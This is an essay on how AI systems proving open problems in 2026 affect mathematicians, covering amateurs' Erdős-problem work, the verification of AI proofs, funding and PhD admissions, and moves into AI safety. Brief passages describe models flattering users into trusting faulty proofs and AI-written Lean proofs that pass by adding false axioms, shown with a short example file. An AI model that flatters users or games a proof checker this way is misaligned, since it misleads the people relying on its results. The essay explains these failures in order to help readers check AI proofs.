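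Some people get angry when a machine finishes first. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, learned about nonsofic groups as an undergraduate. The question of whether they exist dates from 1999. One morning in August, a friend texted her that OpenAI's model had proved that they exist. In *Mathematicians need to act*, she writes that she was first shocked, then angry, and she urges mathematicians not to work with AI companies.

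### Being needed

Scott Aaronson's complaint is more about no longer being needed than about not being first. After OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result in September, he wrote that he did not expect to "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it" (Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026)). He can still prove theorems for pleasure or to understand them, but he expects that the world would get them without him.

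Even before AI, if one person didn't prove a theorem, somebody else usually did later. The first person to prove it saved the others perhaps five or ten years. Aaronson expects AI to reduce that saving to almost nothing.

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argues that mathematicians can accept that a machine may finish first. He says that only a few of them were ever indispensable, and that most scientists make small additions to shared knowledge. He compares them to truck drivers and financial advisers, who don't expect to be heroes and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies.

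One of Smith's readers replied with a story about his father, who worked for an ordinary company but was the local authority on identifying birds. When he was old and ill, strangers at a nature reserve recognized him and reverently asked whether he was who they thought he was. Phone apps now identify the birds. The reader's point was that ordinary people, not only heroes, need to be good at something that others value.

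The reply is convincing, especially for graduate students. Few expected to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they could reasonably hope to know more than anyone else about one small question. One survey respondent finds it hard even to go to seminars when none of the individual work seems likely to matter. Another said the pace of change was affecting their mental health. Departments should treat such distress as a health issue as well as a career issue.

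Avigad answers that mathematicians aren't competing with AI, any more than drivers compete with their cars on speed. He wants them to decide what they value and use the technology for that. This is good advice for someone who only wants to reach the destination, but a courier who delivered letters on foot was competing with cars. Mathematicians who want to be useful by proving theorems are in the courier's position, and they would have to find another way to be useful. Tsimerman has moved to AI safety, and one respondent would consider doing the same.

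### Company

AI can also make mathematics lonelier, even for someone who never uses it. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little AI, and none for generating ideas. They described the problem to a visiting graduate student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. The respondent who told the story was unnerved that the visitor had not warned anyone, but wasn't surprised that AI could solve the problem.

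Several respondents now share less. One used to love talking about unfinished work but is now afraid to. Another no longer puts open problems or future directions in papers. These individual reports don't show how common the change is, but they describe the kind of secrecy that a faster race would encourage.

Relations between students and professors have suffered too. One respondent has several times received an AI-generated proof to check from a professor, and found this insulting because it reduced a collaborator to a proof checker. Another has seen professors tell students who asked for guidance to ask AI instead.

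Others expect the opposite. One thinks that the social side of mathematics may grow as problem solving becomes less central, and that the subject will attract different people. Another is relieved that a long list of new results may count for less, since the pressure to publish was producing bad papers even before AI.

### What chess and Go players did

People often point to chess for reassurance. World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and people kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Not all of them are active players, and many joined because of the pandemic and a popular television series about chess. Still, chess is evidence that a game can thrive for decades after machines become unbeatable.

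The evidence from Go is more mixed. Most professionals kept playing after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. But Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. He had also fallen out with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

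Professional Go players also got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that these players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have made. A smaller gap meant a better human move.

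Human Go players made markedly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves had been. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to break with traditional strategies.

The study compares the years before and after AlphaGo, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Players who train with AI may also score well partly because they have memorized the kind of move that a similar program prefers. Shin and colleagues measured skill but not enjoyment, so the improvement in play is compatible with Lee's retirement. AI can make people better at something while making some of them want to stop.

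The comparison with games is most convincing for people who do mathematics for the pleasure of solving problems or for company. Smith expects the old way of doing mathematics to survive as a hobby or a sport, as sprinting has survived the car. The amateur mathematician Wouter van Doorn compares it to playing the piano. School students still enter the International Mathematical Olympiad, although AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

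The comparison with chess is much less convincing for usefulness and careers. Sponsors and spectators pay to see one person beat another, and a stronger computer doesn't give them that. Even so, only a few chess players live on prize money. Governments and universities pay for mathematics largely because they want results and teaching, and they may not mind where the results come from. Smith disagrees, and thinks society already pays most mathematicians because it values human understanding.

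A champion who loses a game to a computer can still play new games against other people, but once a model proves a conjecture, nobody else can be the first to prove it. People can look for a better proof, as Donald Newman did for the prime number theorem, but they no longer have the excitement of not knowing whether the theorem is true.

The German Mathematical Society stated on 13 November that mathematics is not a closed system like a board game, DeepTech reports. Unlike chess players, who can't change the rules to escape the computer, mathematicians can always ask a new question. That helps their motivation only if they enjoy asking questions as much as answering them, and if a model doesn't answer the new ones just as fast.

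Chess organizers also ban computers from the playing hall and search players for hidden devices, so a player can trust that the opponent is a person thinking alone. Research lacks this protection because it takes months and mathematicians do much of it at home. The research group with the visitor had made a similar rule, but one person outside the agreement was enough to undo it.

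## Amateurs and people returning to research

Amateurs have no job in mathematics to lose, and AI has made it easier for them to do research. A few years ago, someone working alone outside a university had trouble getting access to the literature, so they often couldn't tell which problems were still open. They also had nobody to work with or to check whether their proofs were correct.

Thomas Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com, helped with all four. Paul Erdős published more than 1,000 papers, and although an institute in Hungary had scanned many of them, nobody had collected the problems. In early 2023 Bloom began a list for his own use. Where Erdős had been vague, he worked out the most sensible version of the question. He put a couple of hundred problems online, using ChatGPT to write the code. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and according to Quanta Magazine, strangers then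 started to discuss the problems and correct one another's arguments.

At first, AI helped most by searching the literature. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem 339, which looked too easy to be open, and it gave him a reference to a solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI then helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in roughly four months, mostly by finding old solutions. In the previous 20 months, a total of 111 problems had been moved there from all sources.

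### Wouter van Doorn

Van Doorn, a hobbyist educated in Belgium, is not paid for his mathematics. He earns his salary at a company that handles customer service for other firms.

About ten years ago he almost finished a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. In 2024 he took six months off work to return to the subject, partly because he could see how fast language models were improving. He thought he was still better at mathematics than they were, but didn't know how long that would last. He wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own.

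In October 2025, back at his job, he left the first comment on the page for problem 1102. The problem concerns square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1. For example, 30 is square-free, but 18 is not, because it is divisible by 9. Erdős asked about sequences for which adding any fixed whole number to every member gives only finitely many square-free results. He expected such a sequence to grow quite fast.

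In early November van Doorn posted progress he had made without AI. Terence Tao replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, but after some discussion he accepted that van Doorn was right. The two later wrote a paper together, *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of their translates* (van Doorn and Tao, 2025).

They proved that Erdős's guess was wrong, and the construction is simple enough to follow:

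1. From some point on, let every member of the sequence leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Adding 1 then always gives a multiple of 4, which is not square-free.
2. From a later point, also require remainder 7 when divided by 9, so that adding 2 gives a multiple of 9. The numbers that meet both conditions are 7, 43, 79 and so on, which is every 36th number.
3. Continue in the same way with 25, 49 and the squares of the other primes.

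Each new condition makes the sequence sparser, but you can delay adding it for as long as you like. The sequence must therefore thin out eventually, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

Van Doorn now says, "I don't hold a candle to current AI systems." He gives AI most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas were not his. When he gets a proof from a model, he works through it until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He thinks his versions are easier to read than ChatGPT's. He still enjoys this work, and points out that people who want to play the piano don't hire a machine that plays it better. He used to struggle alone in his room, but now people write to ask whether he would like to think about an idea with them.

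### Liam Price and Kevin Barreto

Price and Barreto knew much less mathematics than the people who had tried these problems before them. They met in 2025 on a Discord server about AI. Price had no advanced training. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate who had failed his first-year exams and returned after a year out. According to the student newspaper Varsity, he had solved one Erdős problem without AI by early December 2025. That month the pair began giving ChatGPT batches of open problems. They found that it made little progress if they said a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problems sound easier.

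Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first open Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had made it once before, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem is about when one product of factorials divides another. For example, 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. Here 5 + 3 exceeds 6 by 2, and the question is how large this excess can be when the numbers are large. The proof shows that it can be about any fixed multiple of log n, where n takes the place of 6.

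*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI alone. But several people helped turn the result into something others could use. Barreto ran GPT-5.2 Pro and then used Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, to write the proof in Lean. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the proof, a user called KoishiChan searched the literature, and Tao suggested further ideas. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, wrote the readable version with help from ChatGPT. The strategy turned out to be close to earlier work by Carl Pomerance, who then extended his own method to get similar results.

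Problem 1196 was a much bigger success. On 13 April 2026 Price, who didn't know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and the model answered after about 80 minutes. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* reports that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had worked on the problem for seven years. Price sent the answer to Barreto, who saw that it might be important and told some experts. Tao explains in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone before had "made a slight wrong turn at move one".

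The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Each member a adds 1/(a log a) to the set's score. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are large, the score can't be much above 1, and Lichtman had lowered the proven limit to about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao, explains the new idea with random chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in a chain divides the ones before it, so the set can contain at most one of them. If the steps are random, the chances of hitting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The model's output suggested a way of choosing the steps that makes these chances closely match what each member adds to the score. The method also settled problem 1217.

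### What the checking loop can catch

Price asks a chatbot for a solution, then pastes the answer into a fresh session and asks it to find errors. He repeats this until he has a solution that looks right. The fresh session doesn't include the conversation that produced the proof, so its check is probably less biased in the proof's favor. But Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the results himself, and he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can.

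A calculation with invented numbers shows why he needs them. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs. Ten are correct and always pass a check, 80 contain errors that a fresh session detects half the time, and 10 contain errors that the model never detects.

| Checks passed | Correct proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Five | 10 | 12.5 | 44% |
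| Any number | 10 | At least 10 | At most 50% |

Repeating the check helps a great deal at first, but it can never remove the errors that the model doesn't see.

Lean removes this limit, and Barreto used it for both 728 and 1196. But someone who doesn't know Lean can still be fooled. In a post from February, Tao warned that a Lean proof written by AI can be worthless if it states the theorem wrongly or adds axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean accepts the following file:

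```
import Mathlib

axiom shortcut : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n

theorem seven_is_even : Even 7 := shortcut 7

#print axioms seven_is_even
```

The first statement assumes that every whole number is even, and the "proof" that 7 is even just uses this assumption. The last line makes Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. An unfamiliar name in that list, such as "shortcut", is a reason not to trust the result.

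### Papers that nobody has read

Bloom says that many people who use AI on these problems can't check what it produces. They ask it to prove a theorem, check the proof and write the paper. Then they post the result, which may be 100 to 200 pages long. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine.

Such a paper takes its author very little effort to produce. A volunteer who reads five pages an hour would need 30 hours for 150 pages, and might find a fatal error only near the end. In the spring, after the news about problem 1196 and the release of GPT-5.5, Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed solutions were awaiting assessment on the Erdős site, up from one or two at a time before. The number had grown to dozens by August.

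This also hurts careful amateurs, because experts have less patience left for them. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Jason Rute, a former mathematician, recalls twice seeing complete outsiders solve problems close to his field. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians took the trouble to check them. Rute wanted the Lean community to publish clear guidance for outsiders. Kevin Buzzard replied that the people who need it most won't read it, because they believe a model that has learned to flatter them.

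### After the companies arrived

In the first months of 2026, hobbyists were ahead of the AI companies. Google DeepMind reported in January that its system had gone through 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Bloom was surprised that most new results nevertheless came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, had heard about the amateurs' claims and wanted to check them. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) describes how he used Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to problem 659.

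Amateurs lost their lead on important problems on 20 May, when OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with a model that the public couldn't use. Bloom recalls, in his part of the remarks by Alon and colleagues, that he had put the problem on a "Top 10" list a month earlier to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI's October papers then settled many of the problems on Bloom's list of the 68 hardest.

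Amateurs can now subscribe to models that are far better than the one Price used, but they can't afford as many attempts as a company. At the estimated $10,000 per solution, solving one problem on Bloom's list would cost about as much as four years of a $200-a-month subscription. Amateurs have better chances with obscure problems, questions of their own, and proofs that need simplifying.

The headlines also gave a wrong picture of how hobbyists worked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries on a public wiki, started by Tao, that tracks AI's contributions to Erdős problems. Up to the end of June, the wiki recorded more collaborations between people and AI, and more literature searches, than cases of AI working alone. People chose what to report, so the counts don't show how often each approach succeeded. Nobody has counted the amateurs who tried and failed.

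OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic all approached Barreto while he was still an undergraduate, an opportunity few amateurs can expect. He told Varsity that he was considering leaving Cambridge to work on AI, but worried that he might get bored and want to do a PhD after all.

### Six steps for a returning amateur

Someone who wants to come back to mathematics now can learn from what went wrong for others.

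1. **Choose a problem.** Read its page and all the comments first, because the wording may be faulty. Problem 728 has easy, uninteresting answers unless you add a condition that rules them out. A famous problem is a poor choice, since companies will be spending far more on it, and experts receive many false proofs of it.

2. **Search the literature.** When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, as he explained in a post quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. The solution may not mention Erdős at all. Gemini found one to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Problem 397 had been a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Ask a model to search for the statement in several different forms, and read the sources it finds.

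3. **Attempt it.** Decide beforehand when you will ask AI for help, because you can't forget a solution once you have seen it. Keep dated notes of your own ideas. If you do use a model, keep the attempt separate from the search. Price's prompt for problem 1196, which readers copied into the Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* (pr337h4m), told the model not to search the internet. That may encourage a new approach, but the model then can't warn you that someone has already solved the problem.

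4. **Verify the proof.** Check every step yourself, then try a fresh session and, if possible, Lean. Don't let the model write the formal statement if a trusted one exists. Google DeepMind maintains a public library of open problems in Lean, and a tool called Comparator checks that a proof establishes the given statement and uses only permitted axioms. The library's statement could still be wrong, so compare it with the original.

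5. **Explain it.** Write the shortest account you can, and say what the main idea is and how it differs from earlier work. Lichtman called the raw proof for problem 1196 "quite poor", and he and Tao had to shorten it to bring out the idea. Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught people anything new about the problem. If you can't answer that, look for a co-author who can before you ask a stranger to read it.

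6. **Disclose what AI did.** Alexeev and colleagues do this well. They link to the run that produced the first proof, say which theorems AI proved first and which ideas came from people, and list the remarks that GPT suggested. *Kernel-Checked Frontier Certificates for Erdős Problem 414* (2026) also states that the authors used Claude throughout, had it review the manuscript in separate sessions, and checked every proof themselves.

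According to The Aperiodical, arXiv makes authors fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. This can be awkward for someone in Price's position, because a person who can't check a proof can hardly take responsibility for it alone. Price could take responsibility for the proof of problem 1196 only because he had co-authors who understood the mathematics.

### Whether to hurry

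Van Doorn's decision in 2024 is the best argument for hurrying. He solved his part of problem 1102 without AI in the autumn of 2025, and less than a year later he thought the models were clearly better than he was. Had he waited until 2026, he might have found the answer already on the website. Amateurs who expected to have more time were wrong. Early in 2026 Barreto thought that the Millennium Prize problems would need a fundamentally new kind of AI, but existing kinds of model solved the first of them in September.

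But hurrying has its own drawbacks. *A Density Method for Bounding Heesch Numbers in 𝔼³* (2026) concerns how many layers of copies can surround a solid shape that doesn't fill space. While the author was working on it, someone else announced a full solution to the problem. The author wrote most of the paper in what the disclosure calls a "6-day haze", and ChatGPT then found a mistake in one lemma. Hurrying had kept the main idea the author's own, but it left no time to repair the lemma, so the author used the model's proof and hopes to replace it one day with a human one.

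Hurrying makes sense for a nearly finished project that you want to be yours, but much less for a new one. A model may well finish the new project first, and a rushed literature search led Barreto to announce a result from 1977. An amateur also has less reason than a postdoc to care about being first, since no job depends on it.

People who do mathematics for pleasure needn't hurry, as long as they enjoy the thinking. Van Doorn's comparison with the piano holds here. But he also says that the website changed his life, and much of what he describes is the company of other people, which is less secure. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to focus on his own work, and Noga Alon no longer tries the problems. If the experts leave and the comments fill up with unread proofs, a newcomer will find it harder to get the kind of reply van Doorn got in November 2025.

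A returning amateur could begin with a problem that AI has already solved and try to find a simpler proof. Most of OpenAI's October papers have had few readers, so there are plenty to choose from, and a clear explanation would also help experts.

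## Jobs, funding and the number of people entering mathematics

Universities employ most research mathematicians, but the money comes from several sources, and only some of it depends on new theorems.

| Source of money | What it mainly pays for | Does it depend on new theorems? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition fees and public money for teaching | Salaries of professors and lecturers, and graduate students who teach | Hardly, though universities choose professors largely for their research |
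| Research grants | Students, postdocs, travel and meetings | Partly |
| Endowments | Posts and prizes that donors have paid for | Only indirectly |
| Companies | Skills such as modelling, programming and AI research | Usually not |

Teaching helps pay for research. D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, explains that many American departments need inexpensive instructors for crowded introductory courses, and that graduate students teach these courses to fund their studies. But academic culture rewards research above all. D'Agostino cites an earlier study at Duke University in which many of these instructors relied on scripts to save time for their own work.

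Grants matter most to people without permanent posts. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, says that an ordinary grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of mathematics, mainly pays junior researchers. Grants also pay for travel, and in Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*, the head of the American Mathematical Society calls meeting and talking "absolutely central" to the field.

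NSF funds mathematicians for more than their theorems. Its August call for proposals, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026), offers about $200 million for 400 to 600 awards. Each proposal should advance at least one of six measures of success. One is publications and other scholarly outputs, and three others concern students and postdocs. The call also encourages applicants to use AI and formal proofs. But reviewers still judge intellectual merit, and in mathematics they have mostly looked for it in an applicant's theorems.

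### Whether universities will keep paying

Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that they will:

- Students will still want human teachers, and universities change slowly. Excellent texts and lectures have been online for years without replacing university courses.
- Donors gave some endowments specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else.
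- Society has long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge as well as its uses.
- There will be more ways to apply mathematics, including in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.
- People with mathematics PhDs have had excellent job prospects outside universities.

Etingof and Gerovitch admit that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction about jobs in mathematics. Their weakest reason for expecting those jobs to survive is that employers value mathematicians' analytical skills, because employers can now get some of those skills from an AI model. Endowments are a safer source of funding, but they pay for only a minority of posts.

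The need for teaching may protect mathematics courses more than it protects jobs. Suppose a department has 40 professors who each teach four courses a year and spend much of their remaining time on research. If the university stopped paying for research and asked everyone to teach eight courses, 20 professors could cover the same timetable, and half the posts would be gone.

One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues asked why a future university should hire new postdocs or professors. Administrators might prefer to spend the money on computing. A mathematics professor at Dartmouth College estimates that a PhD student costs at least $500,000 over five years, though it is unclear what this figure includes. At the $10,000 per solution that Epoch AI's researchers estimated in September, the same money would buy about 50 solutions to hard Erdős problems, so an administrator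 who counted only theorems would choose computing.

A university benefits from a theorem mainly through the reputation of the person who proved it, and would gain much less reputation by buying a theorem from an AI company. It is therefore more likely to cut research posts than to replace them with computing. Daniel Litt described a similar worst case to about 40 people whom OpenAI invited to its offices in August. In his talk, "The End of Mathematics", AI produced so much advanced research that there was little incentive to keep human experts, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. He considers this unlikely, but thinks mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

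### Admissions and grants in 2026

Nobody seems to have published 2026 figures for applications to mathematics PhDs or for academic posts in mathematics. The closest figures cover the United States, and most combine all subjects.

*New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith) reports admissions at 55 leading research universities. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) counts grants up to early September, three weeks before the end of the fiscal year. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) gives the figures for fellowships, which pay for three years of graduate study.

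| Measure | Subjects | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PhD applicants admitted for autumn 2026, compared with 2025 | All | −15% |
| PhD applications from US students | All | +3% |
| PhD applications from international students | All | −21% |
| NSF grants in 2026, compared with the 2021–24 average | Mathematical sciences | Down more than 30% |
| NSF graduate fellowships | All | Nearly 2,600 in 2026, 1,500 planned for 2027 |

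AI is probably not the main cause of any of these falls. Students usually apply around December for the following autumn, so most applicants for 2026 applied before AI had settled any famous conjecture. Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal funding for the cut in admissions, and suggest that immigration policy discouraged international students. Grants in astronomy fell by half, far more than in mathematics, although no AI model has taken over astronomers' work in the same way.

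The government had wanted much deeper cuts. The American Statistical Association's *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (2025) lists a request of $56.8 million for NSF's mathematics division in 2026, compared with a recent budget of about $248 million. Miller and Smith write that the research agencies received adequate budgets from Congress but have been slow to award the money. Zhang cites a report in *Nature* that the White House is also withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a separate project. NSF plans to award over 30 per cent fewer mathematics grants in 2027.

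Students who apply to mathematics PhD programmes this winter will be the first to apply knowing what AI did in the summer and autumn. They will also have at least one fewer department to choose from. On 6 November, more than a month before the application deadline, Dartmouth's mathematicians learned that their PhD programme would admit nobody for 2027–28. It usually takes seven to nine students a year.

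Sun (2026), in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*, reports that the official reason for the pause is a review of the department, and that Dartmouth has not said when admissions will resume. Current students keep their funding. D’Agostino, who earned a doctorate there, notes that the college is trying to cut its spending by $50 million. The professor who estimated the cost of a PhD spoke to Sun anonymously, and mainly blamed falling federal support for theoretical research and the college's own priorities. But they also thought that AI was challenging the traditional PhD, and that administrators now want to know why they should keep such a programme.

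George Washington University paused admissions to its mathematics PhD and four other programmes for 2026–27 to make sure it could pay its existing students. It plans to offer fully funded places again for autumn 2027, so a pause need not lead to closure. Both universities had financial reasons that would have existed without AI, but AI may still make it harder for a department to argue for its places when a university has to save money.

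### Moves to companies and AI safety

Before joining OpenAI, Jacob Tsimerman was so uncertain where mathematics was heading that he accepted new graduate students only if they engaged with AI, according to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* in The Wall Street Journal (Cohen, 2026). After he received the Fields Medal on 23 July, someone asked the four winners what they would do next. Tsimerman said he was starting a job at OpenAI, and another winner said she had absolutely no idea.

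Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, according to Gamburd, but he gave AI safety as his reason for moving. He considers it the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside an AI lab (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). He is on leave from the University of Toronto. In September he also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and became its scientific director. The institute will publish ideas without academic peer review to get them out quickly (Be Giant, *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

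Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that people harshly criticized a mathematician for withdrawing from mathematical research. Students can learn little about the job market from his decision, since he had one of the safest jobs in mathematics and left it because he was worried about AI. His rule for new students matters more to them, because he would no longer supervise a student who prefers to work without AI.

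Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist, had also left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math. On 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, he spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine, he told them they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist", or one very different from what they expected. "You need to brace," he said. The audience was angry and frustrated, and interrupted him with questions on every slide. One student wasn't sure what to take away from the talk.

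The question was fair, because a second-year student can't tell from a warning to brace whether to finish the PhD, learn to program or look for another career. Ono and Tsimerman both work for AI companies, which benefit when people expect rapid progress. But people who expected rapid progress in 2026 have mostly been right, so the two mathematicians' employment isn't a good reason to dismiss the warning.

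Other senior mathematicians are leaving, though nobody seems to have counted them. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician writes that people who have run leading research groups for decades are going to OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The mathematician expects many more to follow and would like them to hear the arguments about that danger first.

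AI safety could employ some of those who leave mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, suggested at the company's August meeting that mathematicians might consider moving into it. One reader of the post about doom has published a survey for mathematicians and a collection of open problems in AI safety, which runs to more than 100 pages and was written with help from Claude and GPT. Another reader thinks many such problems are too vague or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed. Even if they are wrong, someone who enjoys topology may not enjoy AI safety, and a few new institutes can't replace the thousands of university posts that teaching pays for.

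### The argument over "Math 2.0"

Some students want to leave academia even if there are enough jobs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous PhD student announced on 20 October that they were heartbroken and would leave academia after the doctorate. They wrote that they were leaving because the profession was turning into something they had not signed up for, not because of job security or because AI was better at mathematics than they could ever be.

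Terence Tao uses the name "Math 2.0" for a way of doing mathematics in which people spend less effort solving open problems and more explaining, connecting and organizing what is known. The student accepts that this work is valuable but doesn't want to do it for a living. They love spending weeks on a lemma, failing, going for a walk and trying again. When senior mathematicians celebrated OpenAI's October papers because AI would relieve them of technical work, the student wondered whether those mathematicians had forgotten how they became mathematicians.

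The student also asks who will train the people Math 2.0 needs, since senior mathematicians developed their judgment through the technical work that AI now does. Departments could keep independent problem solving in the PhD, but the student doubts that this would be enough. It would be harder to motivate people to spend five years learning a skill they expected to rarely use afterwards.

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied three days later. He had warned in "What should we tell our students?", an 8 October guest post on Tao's blog, that mathematics was "about to lose an entire generation of mathematicians". He had also said in a video that it would be paradoxical not to want to join a field during a scientific revolution, and he suspected that the student's complaint about such remarks was aimed at him.

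In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Lozano-Robledo agrees with much of the complaint. He calls the AI companies' race to produce mathematical results a publicity stunt, and compares the present upheaval to the Industrial Revolution, which harmed many of the people who lived through it. He thinks mathematicians with secure jobs have a duty to protect those without. But he thinks pretending the revolution isn't happening only delays the inevitable. He reminds the student that Tao doesn't speak for all mathematicians, and that nobody has yet decided what the profession will become. He therefore thinks people who see the field heading for disaster should stay and help change its direction.

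Lozano-Robledo's appeal is a good argument to make to professors, who can change what their departments teach and reward without risking their own jobs. A student who stays has much less influence and could lose several years if the effort fails. The appeal would be more persuasive to students if departments first promised them something definite, such as protected time for independent work and jobs where they could continue it.

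Other advisers promise very little. In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) tells a student considering another career that mathematicians, himself included, are extremely concerned and that he can't promise anything. Lance Fortnow used to tell new PhD students that they could compete with famous researchers because even those people had limited time. In Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026), he admits that it is hard to say the same of Claude and ChatGPT. He now tells students to do mathematics if they love it, use AI to go further and stay flexible.

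### How long a smaller intake takes to show

The anonymous student has decided to leave academic mathematics, but most of the 69.9 per cent of survey respondents who had become less likely to stay have not made that decision. Suppose that 100 early-career mathematicians each had a 50 per cent chance of staying, and that the chance fell to 40 per cent for 70 of them. The expected number who stay would fall from 50 to 43. Romero calls the survey a picture of "a dying field", but its results are also compatible with this 14 per cent fall.

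Even a much larger loss would be hard to see at first, because mathematicians have long careers. Imagine a country with 4,000 mathematicians who each work for 40 years. Every year 100 retire and 100 start. If the number who start falls to 50, the total shrinks by 50 a year:

| Years after the intake halves | All mathematicians | Change | In the first ten years of their career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | | 1,000 |
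| 5 | 3,750 | −6.25% | 750 |
| 10 | 3,500 | −12.5% | 500 |
| 20 | 3,000 | −25% | 500 |
| 40 | 2,000 | −50% | 500 |

After ten years the country has lost half of its younger mathematicians but only an eighth of its mathematicians overall, so a government looking only at the total might think that little had happened.

Suppose the intake then returns to 100 a year. The total stays at 3,500 for another 30 years, because 100 people still retire each year, and recovers only when the small cohorts reach retirement. To replace the missing 500 within ten years, universities would have to take in 150 people a year, three times as many as they had been taking. They would need money and supervisors for all of them, and someone who began a PhD in 2036 would probably not have a permanent post before the mid-2040s.

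The model assumes that everybody stays until retirement. If one mathematician in a hundred also left each year, for a company or another career, the total would fall by about 20 per cent in ten years instead of 12.5 per cent. But more people finish PhDs than get permanent posts, so universities could fill their posts for some time even with fewer applicants. They could also recruit from abroad or bring back people who had left.

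It also assumes that the country still needs 4,000 mathematicians. If AI lets fewer people do the necessary work, or universities cut posts as fast as students leave, a small intake may not cause a shortage. If Tsimerman's two-year forecast is correct, demand for mathematicians would change long before smaller cohorts reduced the supply.

Finally, in the model, all mathematicians are interchangeable. But the first to leave may be those who most enjoy long technical work, like the anonymous student, and they are the best prepared to find a subtle error or simplify a thousand-page proof. A country could then lose much of its ability to check and understand AI's mathematics after losing only an eighth of its mathematicians.

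## What work is left for human mathematicians

The number of mathematicians a country needs depends on what they would do. People have proposed at least eight jobs for them: choosing questions, building theories, directing AI, checking proofs, explaining them, criticizing them, teaching, and keeping the tradition alive.

Supporters defend these jobs in two ways. Some say people will stay better than machines at part of the work, while others say people should do mathematics even if machines become better at all of it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak warns against relying on the first defence. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he writes that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

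### What happened to earlier forecasts

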